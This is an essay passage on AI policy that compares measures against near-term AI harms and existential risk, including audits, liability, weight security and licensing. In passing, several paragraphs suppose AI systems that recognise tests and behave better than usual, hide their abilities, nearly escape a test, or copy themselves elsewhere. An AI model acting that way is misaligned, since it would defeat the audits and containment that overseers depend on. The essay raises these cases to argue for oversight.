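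This argument depends on treating the superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Adding it to the original 3,000 biologists cuts civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. He answers that 50,000 people with the necessary skills will exist sooner than such a machine. As a rough guide to how many might have those skills already, he counts about 180,000 people who wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. But if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, it would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting from 2015 to 2026, so either far fewer people have the ability or they are much less likely to use it.

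Sotos also argues that if biotechnology is very likely to destroy civilisation anyway, superintelligence can add little to the risk. But if people followed his advice and made biotechnology safe, superintelligence would make up a larger share of the remaining danger. His argument is a better reason to deal with biotechnology first than to consider superintelligence unimportant.

Screening DNA orders would help protect against both near-term AI harms and existential risk. In 2016 a research team made a relative of the smallpox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. If suppliers checked every order for dangerous sequences, an attack with a synthetic virus would be harder for a terrorist, a terrorist with an AI assistant, and a superintelligence. Even a brilliant plan takes time if it requires billions of doses of a virus, and people could use that time to stop it. A superintelligence might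 invent a weapon that nobody had thought to secure, so screening is incomplete protection, but it doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to align AI.

Governments have so far spent very little on preventing some catastrophic risks. Ord found that the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant.

### Resilience instead of control

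Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe AI is a normal technology, but they give similar advice. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They would protect democratic institutions and civil society, build the technical and political skills needed for defence, and favour measures that help however AI develops. They would also add measures that make sense only if people stay in control of AI.

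*AI as Normal Technology* opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few approved hands. It argues that nonproliferation would fail and that drastic measures against superintelligence could make society less safe if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a company keeps its model secret to prevent bioterrorism and someone steals the model, that protection is gone, but DNA suppliers, disease monitoring and vaccine factories would remain as defenses.

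The sequel, as quoted by the online-learning researcher Stephen Downes, also describes extraordinary interventions as measures that tend to act on anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government. The main objection Narayanan and Kapoor consider is that resilience requires many more people and organisations to act and invest. A few AI companies would pay most of the cost of nonproliferation, while resilience would need money from hospitals, water companies, local governments and taxpayers. Restricting a few companies is also easier to justify than improving the ordinary work of government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the need for such broad action and investment is one reason governments have neglected resilience.

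Resilience works well against fraud, cyberattacks and most pandemics, because people can recover from them and prepare better for the next. It would work much less well against a superintelligence that could overcome all the defences at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect anyone to build one soon. Someone less confident of that could accept nearly all their proposals and still want controls on the most capable systems. Their argument against drastic measures also does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost work, as a review on the legal site Jotwell notes.

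### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that dividing the field into two camps was a mistake because the problems are connected. One of its reasons, which Price quotes, is that decisions about a technology now may severely limit people's later choices. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software, for instance, will have staff, legal powers and experience when it has to inspect something more dangerous, whereas a government without such a regulator will have to start from nothing in an emergency.

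Researchers from different camps might discover that they are working on the same problem if they replaced the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with the more precise distinctions that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed in 2020. For example, a project on AI-generated propaganda and one on permanent dictatorship could need the same data.

Stix and Maas went further in *Bridging the gap* (2021), borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy without having to settle their different reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that its supporters could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Stix and Maas suggested that both camps could work together to protect public debate from manipulation by AI.

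*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their central claim but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, for almost the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

Agreements between groups that support the same measure for different reasons last only until those reasons affect the details. Two groups may both want independent audits, but if the auditors have 100 days, somebody must decide how many to spend looking for racial bias and how many looking for deception. The groups then argue about priorities again, though over a much smaller question than whether to have audits at all.

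Sætra and Danaher argued in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) that people in that debate should separate the assessment of a risk from the politics around it. For example, whether a model hides its abilities is a question about risk, separate from the political question of whether an executive benefits from talking about extinction. They warned that if the camps keep fighting, society may fail to manage either kind of danger. Price argues that limited money is itself a reason to cooperate, since separate specialists can easily duplicate each other's work.

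### Nine measures compared

The table gives a rough judgement of nine common proposals.

| Measure | Effect on near-term harms | Effect on existential risk | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Large, if victims can report too | Moderate, if it includes near misses | AI companies, organisations that use AI, regulators |
| Independent audits | Large for known faults | Moderate, limited by the quality of tests | AI companies and their customers |
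| Liability | Large where a victim can prove the cause | Small to moderate | AI companies, insurers, customers |
| Interpretability research | Small so far | Potentially large | AI companies, foundations, taxpayers |
| Security of model weights | Small | Large if theft or escape is a main danger | AI companies |
| Limits on open release | Mixed | Moderate | Small companies, researchers, users in poorer countries |
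| Compute licensing | Very small | Potentially large | Large developers, taxpayers, would-be competitors |
| Halt to frontier training | Small, mostly through extra time | Potentially very large, if enforced | AI companies, investors, people waiting for new benefits |
| Bias and data rules | Large | Small | Organisations that build or use AI |

Incident reporting may offer the most agreement for the least money, but the rules determine which incidents are recorded. A law that covers only catastrophes at leading companies would leave out a wrongful arrest, and a public database of victims would leave out an agent that nearly escaped from a test. Injured people could report to a public register, while AI companies' staff report near misses through a confidential system like the one NASA has run for pilots since 1976. The aviation regulator often waives penalties for pilots who report unintentional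 mistakes to that system.

Audits have a record of success with bias, since companies greatly reduced the errors in their programs after Buolamwini and Gebru tested them. Looking for dangerous abilities is harder, because a capable system might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Audits also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but a ten-thousandth for one that earns $10 billion. Exempting small companies would solve this problem for audits aimed at existential risk, since those companies rarely train the most capable systems, but audits aimed at near-term harms would then miss many companies that sell flawed software to police forces and employers.

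Courts can't hold anyone liable after extinction, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial solution, that they award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose an escaped AI system does $1 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The average loss from taking that risk was about $101 million, so a company that pays only $1 million has little reason to be more careful. Judges would have to estimate that 1-in-1,000 chance, which is about as hard as estimating the probability of extinction.

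Kasirzadeh gives interpretability as an example of a method that has moved from work on near-term harms to work on existential risk. Researchers first wanted models whose decisions people could understand, partly to detect discrimination, and now also examine the inner workings of large models for signs of dangerous goals. But someone refused a loan needs a reason she can check and dispute, and a map of the model's internal calculations may be no use to her, so the two kinds of work share tools more than results. Funding both still has almost no downside, apart from the risk that a better understanding of models also speeds up AI development.

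Securing a trained model's weights mainly protects against theft by criminals or governments, but it would also make it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere. It does little for victims of today's harms, because the programs that hurt them are mostly free or available to buy. Strict security slows a company's own researchers and may keep outsiders from examining the model, so it works best when auditors have secure access.

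Limiting the open release of models would reduce some near-term harms and worsen others. Anyone can download an openly released image model, remove its safeguards and use it to make sexual pictures of a classmate, and the developer can't recall it. But open models also let independent researchers look for bias, and let small companies and poorer countries avoid depending on a few American or Chinese firms. For existential risk, being unable to recall a model matters more as models become more capable. That suggests restricting only models that tests show to be above a certain level of danger, which would leave most open models unaffected.

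Compute licensing would require government permission to train a system with more than a certain amount of computing power. It is meant to address superintelligence and would hardly affect the harms in the news. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic, and police can run facial recognition on ordinary computers. A halt to training the most capable systems would also leave existing programs in use. It might slow the loss of junior jobs and give legislators time to catch up, but someone who cares only about near-term harms could get more from less drastic measures.

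Rules on bias and data mainly address near-term harms. They directly protect people who apply for jobs, loans and benefits, but making a hiring program perfectly fair would not teach developers how to control a superintelligence. Rules about what goes into training can serve both aims, because developers who learn to remove racist material could use some of the same methods to remove instructions for making dangerous viruses, if someone asks them to look for both.

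### Conflicts that remain

The most serious conflict is over the concentration of power. Licences, secret weights and limits on open release all tend to leave the most capable AI with a few companies and governments. LeCun considers this the biggest danger. Under the wider definition of existential catastrophe, a permanent dictatorship counts as one, so these measures could reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

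Suppose licensing lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship from 1% to 1.5%. Licensing is then worthwhile unless dictatorship is more than twice as bad as extinction. If it raised the risk of dictatorship to 3%, it would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than half as bad as extinction. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, but the design of a licensing system can affect them. A licensing body with published decisions, judicial review and an expiry date would be harder to abuse than one that answers only to a president.

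Enforcement could also come to threaten privacy. Inspecting a few enormous data centres would hardly affect anyone's privacy, but as better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous systems on less hardware, inspectors would have to look at more and smaller computers. Government monitoring of companies could then grow into surveillance of citizens, one of the near-term harms that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear could become permanent.

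Openness can also help one aim at the expense of the other. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data, so that outsiders could find bias and see whose work the companies had used. But publishing everything about how a company trains its best model would help less careful rivals copy it. Companies could publish what affects the public and show the rest only to auditors. That would satisfy most people who worry about theft, but not those who distrust auditors the companies have chosen.

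Measures against existential risk and measures against near-term harms both delay benefits, though different ones. A halt to frontier training would let hospitals keep adopting existing AI but delay any cures that need a more capable system. Rules on bias and safety in medicine would slow adoption but not training. People who want the benefits soon should therefore object to the rules if they think existing AI is good enough to provide them, and to the halt if they think it isn't. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay summarize his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means the spread of AI into ordinary use. But a hospital or police force that adopts a program before anyone has tested it may harm the people it is supposed to help.

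Legislators may give up one aim to secure the other when they bargain. AI companies might accept a national law on catastrophic risk if it also cancelled state laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Supporters of the national law would then have to choose between protections people already have and a possibly larger reduction in a risk that is much harder to measure. They could avoid some of these choices by asking for national rules that set a minimum and allow states to exceed it.
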